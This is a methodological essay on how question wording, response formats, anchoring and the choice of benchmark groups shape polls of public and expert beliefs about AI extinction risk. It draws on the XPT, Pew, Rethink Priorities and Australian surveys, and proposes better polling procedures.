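While running the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten probabilities for comparison, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance". This time the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

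| How the graduates answered | Median, extinction by AI by 2100 | Compared with superforecasters (0.38%) | Compared with AI experts (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a percentage | 2% | About 5 times higher | A third lower |
| As "1 in X", after ten examples | 1 in 30 million | About 110,000 times lower | 900,000 times lower |

Someone could cite the first row and the superforecasters to show that the public exaggerates the danger, or the second row and either group to show that the public is complacent. By the rule of comparing the public with a range of benchmarks, here 0.38% to 10%, an answer of 2% isn't an error and 1 in 30 million is an enormous underestimate. Neither answer is above the range, so the survey doesn't support the claim that these graduates exaggerate the risk, and whether they underestimate it depends on how the institute asked.

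The lower answers are hard to take literally. A species with a 1 in 15 million chance of dying out every 78 years would last more than a billion years on average. The graduates' figure was also supposed to include nuclear war, pandemics and AI, yet the median superforecaster put the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 1 in 23,000 by 2100.

The percentages may be no more literal. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament, someone suggested that some people just want to say that extinction by AI is possible but extremely unlikely, and that they choose very different numbers depending on the format. To give "1 in a million" as a percentage, they would have to write 0.0001%. Many people would write 1% instead, which is 10,000 times higher.

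The graduates' view of how AI compared with other risks changed much less than their estimates did. The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000 between the two surveys and the median for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, but the AI median only went from 40% of the all-cause median to 50%. So the surveys give some evidence that these graduates saw AI as a large part of total extinction risk, but very little evidence of how large they thought the total was.

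### Format or examples

The follow-up survey changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change lowered the answers. The graduates were also answering for the second time, and some may have thought about the subject in between.

Commenters on the announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the format alone would be enough, because people mostly see odds such as "1 in a million" for winning the lottery, and percentages for things like elections, where the chances are usually between 5% and 95%. Another suspected the examples, several of which were extremely unlikely events.

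A split-ballot experiment, in which random groups get different versions of a question, could settle this. It would need at least four groups:

| | No examples | Same ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Group A | Group B |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Group C | Group D |

Group B would see the examples as percentages, with the chance of dying from lightning given as about 0.0003%. If the examples caused the fall, groups B and D would give low answers and A and C high ones. If the format caused it, C and D would give low answers and A and B high ones. If both had some effect, D would give the lowest answers and A the highest, with B and C in between.

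As one commenter proposed, a fifth group could answer as "1 in X" after seeing only everyday examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. If this group's answers were much higher than group D's, people would be responding to how small the probabilities in the examples are. With 912 people, each of the five groups would have about 180, enough to detect a 600,000-fold difference but not to tell a median of 2% from one of 3%.

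The same experiment would be worth running on experts, because the XPT collected their forecasts as percentages too. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the staff but expected it to be smaller for tournament participants. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If the experts' answers moved half as far as the graduates' did on a logarithmic scale, their median of 3% would become roughly 1 in 26,000.

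Wording affects experts' answers too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, some researchers forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

### Numbers already in view

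Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have already seen. Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues demonstrated it for risks in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), which asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They told some participants that motor vehicle accidents kill about 50,000 people a year, and others that electrocution kills about 1,000. Both figures were true and meant only to give participants a starting point. Those given the smaller figure gave lower estimates for most of the other causes.

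The participants mostly agreed on which causes were more common than others, whichever figure they had seen. In the survey of graduates, too, the comparison between risks was steadier than the numbers. Lichtenstein and her colleagues also found that people tend to overestimate how common rare causes of death are and underestimate how common frequent ones are. Any estimate of a very small risk is therefore likely to be too high, unless something like a list of examples of tiny risks lowers it.

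Asking people about a rare event may change how likely they think it is. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), the institute's staff write that people usually treat the probability of very unlikely events as zero, but overestimate it once someone asks them to think about it. They call this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist associated with the idea that measuring something can disturb it. If they are right, most people have no probability in mind before a pollster asks, so a poll can't recover one.

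A response scale can act as an anchor even if it contains no examples. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a series of polls in which about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI, if people develop it, is to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Participants typed a number into a box, moved a slider, or chose from buttons showing ranges. Those who used the buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

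AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy", and the polls raise doubts about how much thought participants gave to any of their answers. Participants read an argument about the danger of AI and then gave a second estimate. They rated a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to producing music, among the three most compelling of the eleven. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. Slider users changed their answers most, probably in part because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. The overall median of 11% and average of 24% therefore deserve little weight, but the effect of the buttons fits what others have found about scales.

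The choice of ranges also matters. In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), adapted a question that AI Impacts had put to researchers. The researchers could write any number, and their median was 5%, but the audience had to choose one of seven ranges. The lowest covered everything under 5%, including "impossible", and the highest covered everything above 95%. The middle range, from 40% to 60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip".

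Before the talk, the median answer was in that middle range. Someone with no idea might well choose the middle button. Six of the seven buttons are for probabilities of 5% or more. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the XPT would both have chosen the lowest range, so the survey would have shown no difference between them.

The buttons can't explain the whole difference between the audience and the researchers. People who go to a talk based on a book with that title are likely to be worried already. Their question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, while the researchers' question didn't, and two years of rapid AI progress separated the surveys. Kestin and Soares list the ranges as one of several possible reasons for the difference and acknowledge that moving up one button can mean a change of 20 percentage points. They also report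 that the event, a short talk followed by a two-sided conversation and audience questions, raised the average estimate of the 89 people who answered both times from 50.5% to 56.9%. An hour of argument changed this audience's estimates far less than a different question changed the college graduates' estimates, although the two changes aren't strictly comparable.

### "Fifty-fifty" and the other ways to die

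Some people say 50% when they mean that they don't know, because "fifty-fifty" is an everyday phrase for being unsure. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described the problem in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999). When people may answer with any percentage, 50 turns up suspiciously often. The excess shrinks when they mark their answer on a numbered scale from 0 to 100. This problem was one reason to be wary of the smoking surveys, where many people said that 50 in 100 smokers would get lung cancer.

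The effect on a median can be large. Suppose that 60 of 100 people have a view on the chance that AI causes human extinction, and half of them say 1% or less. The other 40 have no view and say 50%. The median of all 100 answers is then near the top of the answers from the 60 with a view. If ten of those 60 say 10% or more, the reported median could be close to 10%, about ten times the median of those 60.

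Pollsters can explain what probabilities mean before asking for them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told participants that an event is 50% likely if it is "equally likely as unlikely" to occur, and that 0% means it is certain never to occur. This probably helps people who would otherwise use 50% loosely. Someone who understands the definition but has no idea what number to give still needs a way to say so.

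Answers can also be inflated by subadditivity, where people's estimates for the parts of something add up to more than their estimate for the whole. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judged that a randomly chosen American had a 58% chance of dying of natural causes. Other people estimated the chances for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. Naming a cause makes it easier to imagine, and people thinking about one cause easily forget to allow for the others.

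The clearest example in the smoking dispute is Annenberg-II, where the average estimate for lung cancer nearly halved once people had to allow for other causes of death. A pollster who asks only about extinction by AI may get an inflated answer for the same reason. Listing the other dangers would help, but the list itself can affect the answers. Viscusi complained about the order of causes in Annenberg-II. Someone who has no idea may also divide the total evenly among the causes listed, so listing "engineered pandemics" and "natural pandemics" separately would lower the share for AI.

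A gentler check is to let people see whether their answers fit together. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post by Morris, suggested telling a person something like "your estimate for all biological risks is 1% and your estimate for natural pandemics is 0.8%, so you think natural pandemics are 80% of the biological risk", and then letting them change their answers. This doesn't push them towards any particular number, but it only works for people willing to go through the arithmetic with the pollster.

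### Blank spaces, lists and rating scales

Most polls avoid probabilities altogether. Between 2022 and 2024, pollsters used at least four other ways to find out whether people expect AI to cause human extinction, and the results varied widely:

| Poll | What people did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, spring 2023 | Rated the likelihood, with no date | 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely |
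| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Rated the likelihood within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| The same poll | Rated the likelihood within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| The same poll | Picked the single likeliest cause from a list | 4% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, US, April 2023 | Named three likely causes, with no list | 12% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Picked up to three causes from a list | 17% |
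| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Named three likely causes, with no list | 9% |

So in spring 2023, the share of Americans who seemed to expect extinction by AI ranged from 4% to 44%, depending on the poll. These results don't contradict one another, because each poll measured something different. Someone could think extinction by AI is "somewhat likely" at some point in the next thousand years, unlikely within 50 years, and less likely than nuclear war over both periods.

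When people pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, their answers show which danger they rank first, but not how likely they think extinction from AI is. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 42% chose nuclear war and 8% chose a pandemic. Someone who thinks nuclear war has a 30% chance of causing extinction and AI has a 25% chance would choose nuclear war, but so would someone who puts the chances at 0.01% and 0%.

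Open questions measure what comes to mind. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 to name the three things most likely to cause extinction within 100 years, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. In 2023, YouGov gave the British public a list to choose from, and 17% chose AI. The list seems to have made a difference. YouGov's respondents picked only about two causes each, while nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three, so YouGov's percentages should have been lower. They were lower for climate change (38%) but higher for AI.

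Rethink Priorities raised two possibilities without choosing between them. Many people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry that saying so would look silly, and seeing it on a list reassures them.

Rethink Priorities partly tested the second in its earlier American poll by asking people what share of the public they thought would call extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% called it that likely themselves. People who are embarrassed about their own opinion may be more honest about other people's, so this could mean that some were hiding their fear. But respondents could equally have overestimated how worried others are, and the gap between 9% and 13% is small.

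Repeating one question lets a pollster measure change without knowing exactly what the answers mean. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans naming AI in answer to its open question rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Each survey had about 300 participants, so the margin of error on the last figure is around five percentage points, much smaller than the rise. The organisation sensibly counted "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology", though a different rule would have shifted every figure.

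The Existential Risk Observatory also asked for probabilities but trusts those answers less, because many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as a danger to humanity. That is a good reason to doubt the numbers, but the open question can't replace them. It requires everyone to name three causes, even people who think extinction is practically impossible, so the 24% must include some who think the risk is tiny. The open question measures awareness, as the Observatory intended, not whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk.

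How pollsters describe AI can matter as much as the form of the answer. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether "computers that can think for themselves" would do more good or harm, and 9% expected more good. A few months later, 48% of respondents to the Rethink Priorities poll expected more good than harm. Monmouth's phrase may have made people think of frightening machines. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm, which it thought might have increased the share of neutral answers, but that share was 19%, compared with 46% in Monmouth's poll. The reason for these differences is uncertain because the polls used different samples at different times.

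### A vote share reported as a probability

People are sometimes asked for a percentage that isn't a probability. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that, in the first results from its standing panel, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress.

The organisers hadn't asked for either chance. They had described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that the answers are forecasts of vote shares. For example, a party forecast to get 55% of the vote can have a 90% chance of winning.

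Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, but if it doesn't, she expects 15% to say so anyway. Her average forecast for the share choosing "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% plus 0.8 × 15%, or 30%. The share she thinks most likely is 15%. Either answer fits her instructions, but neither is the 20% that a reader of the announcement would want to know. Which one she should give depends on how the organisers score her. They used squared error, which rewards giving the average.

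The organisers had a good reason for the odd question. They wanted to score the forecasts in 2030, when people might still disagree about whether progress had been rapid but anyone could count the panel's votes. However, the question made experts forecast both the technology and their colleagues' opinions of it, and at least one participant admitted afterwards to having answered the simpler question. The panel also included about 1,400 members of the public, who were probably no better at spotting the difference, so comparing their answers with the experts' would show little about which group expects faster progress.

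Another complaint was that participants couldn't choose "none of these". Even the slow scenario included household robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, so someone who expected less still had to choose it. An author of the panel's report defended the scenarios but agreed that the results should say "best matching". The institute also corrected its wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Karger argued that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence and that the criticism did not affect them much, which seems fair.

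The error would matter more to someone calculating a benchmark. To combine the panel's forecasts of an AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress into one figure, they would need the probability of each scenario. If they used 23% as the probability of rapid progress, they would be treating a guess about votes as a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

### A procedure for asking

The institute's staff planned to test whether skilled forecasters give consistent answers about very small probabilities, and whether those answers are accurate in simulated worlds where the true probability is known (Morris). A co-author of the panel's report said in late 2025 that the institute was also testing how question format affects the panel's answers. In the meantime, pollsters can at least measure how much a question's form affects the answers, and avoid the known mistakes.

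1. **Use two formats and assign them at random.** Half the sample could answer in percentages and the other half as "1 in X", both without examples. The pollster should say in advance that the public is wrong only if both halves fall on the same side of the range of benchmarks. If one half says 2% and the other says 1 in 10,000, the honest result is that the public doesn't seem to overestimate the risk, and that the poll can't show whether it underestimates it.

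2. **Ask for counts with and without AI.** Like Krosnick's paired questions about smokers and nonsmokers, these could ask people to imagine 100,000 worlds like ours where companies build AI far more capable than people, and say in how many of them humans have died out by 2100. They would then do the same for 100,000 worlds where nobody builds it. A large number such as 100,000 is necessary because the smallest possible answer above zero out of 1,000 is 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in 2026 by asking its panel about catastrophes from any cause as well as those caused by AI. It then calculated AI's share of the risk for each person before taking the median. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two thirds of the risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow.

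3. **Let people say "don't know".** The pollster should explain that 50% means as likely as not, offer "don't know" as a separate answer, and report how many people chose it. This has a cost, because people who have a vague but real opinion may take the easy way out, and those who remain may hold stronger views than the public as a whole. Offering the option to a random half of the sample would show how much it changes the median.

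4. **Check whether people can handle small numbers.** Before the main question, people could say which is likelier, a 1 in 1,000 chance or a 1 in 100,000 chance, and write 0.1% as "1 in X". Those who get these wrong may have given an answer far from what they meant. The pollster should report the results with and without them, since leaving them out altogether would make the sample less like the public. Pinsent proposed another aid, which is to ask first whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and only then for a number. The steps could themselves influence the answer, so a random half of the sample should start from the smallest.

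5. **Publish the full distribution.** A median can hide a divided public. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15% for extinction by AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. A critic who saw only the median would call the public alarmed, and one who saw only the most common answer might call it calm. The pollster should therefore report the shares who answered zero, exactly 1%, exactly 50%, and each range in between.

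## Compare like with like

To show that the public misjudges AI risk, a critic needs a well-asked question and another group's answer to compare with the public's, often from a survey of experts. A gap between the two can show that the public is mistaken only if both groups answered the same question about the same harm at about the same time. The groups must also differ in what they believe about the risk. If one group merely wants more safety than the other, neither has made a factual error.

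### The same words for both groups

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close to meeting these conditions. Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in the same words. The adults answered in mid-August 2024. Most of the experts probably answered in October, because Pew sent most of their invitations on 3 October and the earlier ones drew very few replies.

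| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| It will be negative | 35% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |

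The broadest question, whether AI's impact will be positive or negative, is the hardest to mark right or wrong. Two people who both expect AI to improve medicine and put people out of work could give opposite answers if they weigh those effects differently. The question about "major harm to humans" asks for a likelihood but doesn't define the harm, so an expert who pictured a catastrophe and a member of the public who pictured scams would have been estimating the likelihood of different things.

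The question about jobs is a better test of belief because it specifies the harm, the cause and the period. The public was more pessimistic than the experts about jobs overall (64% against 39%), which a critic could cite as evidence that the public overestimates job losses. But when Pew asked about ten occupations one by one, an average of 45% of each group expected fewer jobs. The public was more pessimistic about teachers (43% against 31%), doctors and musicians, while the experts were more pessimistic about lawyers (38% against 23%) and above all truck drivers (62% against 33%).

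Ten occupations are a small part of the economy, so we can't infer from the averages what will happen to total employment. But they suggest that the two groups disagree less about which work AI will take over than about whether other work will replace it. Of the experts, 19% expected AI to lead to more jobs overall, compared with 5% of the public. Whether it will is a question for labour economists, and someone who has published a paper on image recognition has no obvious advantage in answering it.

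Some of the gaps Pew found between the public and AI experts could exist even if both groups are right. Asked whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit them personally, 43% of the public and 15% of the experts said harm. The experts work with AI for a living and most of the public doesn't, so AI may affect the two groups differently. The gap in concern about job loss may have the same explanation.

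The public and experts barely differ on inaccurate information, and experts were more pessimistic about elections, with 61% expecting AI to have a negative effect compared with 50% of the public. The public therefore fears AI more than experts do only for some harms.

### Who the experts were

"There's no definitive source of who is an AI expert," Giancarlo Pasquini, a Pew researcher, said in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*. Pew listed 8,377 people who in 2023 and 2024 had presented or published at 21 conferences, from NeurIPS, a leading academic conference, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. About 12% of them completed Pew's survey. Of those, 40% were students and 74% were men. Pew says the results represent only the experts who responded.

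In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk: Myth or Reality?* (2001), the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies that had compared how experts and the public judge risks. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. Many of the apparent differences could have come from the experts' sex rather than their expertise, because experts are more often men, and men tend to rate risks lower than women do, whatever their job.

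Pew's figures allow a rough check of that explanation. Among men, 63% of experts and 22% of the public expected AI's impact to be positive. Among women, 36% of experts and 12% of the public did. If half the experts had been women, about 50% of them would have expected a positive impact instead of 56%. So the shortage of women explains about 6 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Education may explain more, since 86% of the experts had a postgraduate degree.

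Rowe and Wright's point about accuracy is harder to answer. Few of the studies they reviewed had compared either group's judgments with true rates, so the studies could show that experts and the public disagreed but not which group was wrong. Experts may still know more than the public. For example, we can trust an epidemiologist's figure for lung cancer over a layperson's without such a study, because epidemiologists have counted the cases. AI researchers who forecast employment in 2044 have no such counts, so their disagreement with the public is weak evidence that the public is wrong.

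### A gap about the speed of progress

Experts and the public can also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Suppose an AI company surveyed its staff and a sample of the public, and 90% of the staff but only 40% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Suppose also that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

That agreement would rule out the easiest explanation of the gap, that the public doesn't know how good AI is. Roshni Modhvadia, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told Communications of the ACM that AI researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, in which people distrust AI because they don't understand it. Better information about today's AI wouldn't close such a gap, because the groups would disagree only about what comes next.

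This would be a gap in belief, and the outcome in 2030 would settle much of it, although people might argue about what counts as a Nobel-level discovery. But 90% and 40% are shares of people, not probabilities, and shares can make a disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose people say they "expect" something when they put its chance above 50%, and individual estimates in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Then the average employee would put the chance at about 69% and the average member of the public at about 46%, so the 50-point gap in shares would come from a 23-point gap in belief.

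The staff might know things the public doesn't, if they worked with models the company hadn't released. But the staff who believed most in the company might also have been the most likely to respond.

Scientific discoveries are benefits, but such a gap would bear indirectly on risk because many experts think fast progress is more dangerous. The 2026 expert panel thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If the staff were right about the speed, people who expected slow progress would be more likely to underestimate the danger. On Pew's question about major harm, however, the public looks more alarmed than the experts. A critic could therefore conclude that the public is too calm or too alarmed, depending on whether the question is about the speed of progress or about harm.

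### Likelihood, risk, benefit and value

Pew's question about positive and negative impact combines several judgments. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany tried to separate them in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely each was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. About 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts completed the survey. The team converted the six-point scales to run from −100 to +100.

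| What AI does within ten years (public / experts) | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 71 statements | 13 / 25 | 35 / 19 | −5 / 15 | −20 / −4 |
| Destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −29 / −76 | −43 / −81 |
| Can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −24 / −33 | −46 / −51 |
| Is misused by criminals | 68 / 91 | 68 / 78 | −27 / −62 | −66 / −92 |
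| Supervises our private life | 56 / 61 | 67 / 65 | −28 / −4 | −51 / −67 |
| Carries out medical diagnoses | 47 / 79 | 21 / 5 | 32 / 54 | 16 / 61 |

On average, the experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky, more useful and less negative than the public did. But they were more certain than the public that criminals would misuse AI, and they rated that risk higher.

The extinction row shows how little the ratings mean if anyone takes them literally. The public gave the destruction of humanity a value of −43 and the supervision of private life −51, as if people would sooner die out than have AI watch them. The experts' risk ratings are nearly as odd. They rated the risk of AI destroying humanity at 31 and of AI supervising private life at 65. They can't have meant severity, because nothing is more severe than the end of humanity. They probably mixed severity with likelihood,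 each in their own way. (The paper's text says that the public felt more negatively than the experts about AI destroying humanity, but its own table shows the reverse.)

Haste probably explains some of this. The typical participant gave 75 ratings and answered the other questions in under ten minutes. The scales also had no midpoint, so someone with no opinion would have had to pick one of the two middle points, which average out at zero. If a quarter of the public agreed with the experts that AI won't destroy humanity and the rest chose between the two middle points at random, the public's likelihood rating would be −19, almost exactly the −20 that the team found. In that case, most of the public had no opinion and in effect answered fifty-fifty. Guessing can't explain the rating for loss of control, because the public's average was on the other side of zero from the experts'. The two groups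 do seem to have disagreed about that.

The expert data are weak as well. The team recruited through its own contacts and publicly available email addresses, and asked people to pass the invitation on. Asked how much they knew, 62 of the 119 respondents chose "basic knowledge" or "well-informed" rather than "expert" or "recognized authority". About 25 of the 119 rated each statement, so a gap of 20 points on any single one could easily be due to chance.

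The date of the survey also matters. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) described the results in July 2026, but the fieldwork took place mainly in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The public then leaned towards thinking that AI would be more intelligent than humans within ten years (18), and the experts leaned slightly against it (−6). A critic using these experts as a benchmark would have said that the public overestimated AI progress. Since then, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project have come to expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, which makes the public's answer look better than the experts'.

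The team's most quoted conclusion is that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does when weighing it against benefit. The team used regression, a statistical method that estimates how closely one rating follows another while a third stays fixed. In comparisons between people, benefit had a weight of 0.62 and risk a weight of 0.20 in the experts' overall judgments of value, so benefit counted about three times as much. Among the public, the weights were 0.70 and 0.36, so benefit counted about twice as much.

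The conclusion depends on comparing people. An appendix instead compares statements, to see whether the ones a group found riskier were also the ones it disliked. Risk then had almost the same weight in both groups, 0.48 for the experts and 0.50 for the public. Both results could be right if many members of the public are for or against AI in general and rate everything accordingly. The data fit this explanation. People who saw more risk in AI also saw less benefit, and the correlation was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). So the experts may react to a risky prospect much as everyone else does. Even if they did care less about risk, that would be a difference in values, and no benchmark could show which weight was correct.

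### Dread

Brauner's team borrowed its method from Slovic, the psychologist who argued with Viscusi over smoking, and his colleagues Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups in Oregon and 15 experts from around the country to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth, below swimming and X-rays.

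The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, and the public's followed it much less closely. But the people who ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk also estimated that it killed few people in an average year. They seem to have meant something other than annual deaths by "risk", so the mismatch doesn't show that they had their facts wrong.

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes what the public means by "risk". People's ratings of many hazards fell into two main clusters, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it hurts. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they called it and the more strictly they wanted the government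 to regulate it. AI that escapes human control and kills everyone would score near the top on dread and high on unfamiliarity. The public could therefore call AI riskier than experts do even if both groups gave the same probability of disaster.

Slovic thought this broader idea of risk deserved respect, and he had a point. Someone who would rather face a thousand separate deaths than one accident that kills a thousand people hasn't miscalculated. The experts of 1979 were also a doubtful standard. They included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, and probably few of them knew much about more than a handful of the 30 hazards.

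However, a difference in values can hide a factual error. People dreaded nuclear power partly because they thought an accident could be catastrophic, and many of those who gave it a low death toll for an average year thought a disastrous year could bring tens of thousands of deaths or more. How often reactor accidents are likely to happen and how many people they would kill are questions of fact. If the public's answers were far too high, part of its dread rested on a mistake, however reasonable it is to care about catastrophes. Similarly, experts who say they simply put more weight on AI's benefits may also be underestimating the harm.

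### A wish set beside a forecast

In SARA 2025, an Australian survey that Noetel described, 94% of 933 people expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. He clearly uses "expected" to mean "demanded", not "predicted". His article compares this with expert assessments that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. It doesn't show how he got these multiples, but the medians from the 2022 tournament, the XPT, reproduce both.

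| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| Multiplied by 800 million deaths | 16 million | 96 million |
| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Multiplied by 8 billion deaths | 30 million | 240 million |
| Total expected deaths | 46 million | 336 million |
| Per year, over 75 years | 620,000 | 4.5 million |
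| Divided by 150 airline deaths a year | About 4,100 | About 30,000 |

If he calculated it this way, he counted some deaths twice, because catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity include extinction. That hardly changes the result. The calculation also spreads a possible future catastrophe evenly over 75 years, which matters more. The article calls the resulting average the level of risk that Australians "currently face", but most of the risk the forecasters estimated could lie decades away.

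The multiple also depends on the unit. Noetel gives the risk of flying as 1 death in 30 million flights, and someone who asks for aviation-level safety might want each use of AI to be as safe as a flight. Suppose a billion people each use AI once a day. At 1 death in 30 million uses, AI would kill about 12,000 people a year and still meet that standard. The superforecasters' 620,000 deaths a year would then be about 50 times too many, rather than 4,000 times.

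The larger problem is that the two groups answered different questions. The Australians said in 2025 how safe AI should be, and the forecasters said in 2022 how dangerous it would be. The harms differ too, since someone asked about the safety of "AI systems" may have thought of medical software or driverless cars. Noetel reports whom Australians trust and what risks they would accept, but not how risky they think AI is. An Australian in the 94% could think that AI is already as safe as flying or that it will probably kill everyone. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) has the more accurate title, because an expectation gap may be a good reason to regulate AI but doesn't show that anyone has misjudged AI's risk.

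Another poll of Australians did ask about the risk itself. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% of 3,543 people said AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. Many of the other 75% probably meant that the risk was too small to worry about, and a superforecaster might have said the same. If they meant that there is no risk at all, that would be an underestimate by almost any expert's figures. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that 64% of Australians say the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, 12 points more than in 2024. That answer again mixes a belief with a value judgment.

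*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) showed how to ask people both how risky they think an activity is and how much risk they would accept. Its 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, rated the riskiness of 30 activities. They then said whether each activity's level of risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be. If a survey asked both questions about AI, a critic could compare the risk ratings with expert forecasts and treat the answers about acceptable risk as a matter of what people want.

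The pair would also show whether a wish rests on a mistaken belief. Someone may ask for aviation-level safety because she assumes AI is already nearly that safe and closing the gap would require little sacrifice. If she learned that the superforecasters' figures imply a 4,000-fold reduction in risk, which might mean stopping the most advanced work altogether, she might settle for less safety or want the work stopped. Her first answer would have looked like a pure preference because nobody had asked what she believed about the risk.

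One SARA question comes close to isolating values because it states the probabilities. SARA asked Australians about delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and 80% were in favour. AI researchers could answer the same question. If about 80% of them also supported the delay, most of the dispute between the public and the experts would be about how large the risk is, and a benchmark would matter a great deal. If only 30% did, the two groups would still disagree about the delay after agreeing on the size of the risk.

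## Score the public where the answer is known

Some questions about AI that people argued over a few years ago now have answers. Researchers can score anyone who made numerical forecasts on them beforehand, which is a sounder test of accuracy than comparing one group's opinion with another's.

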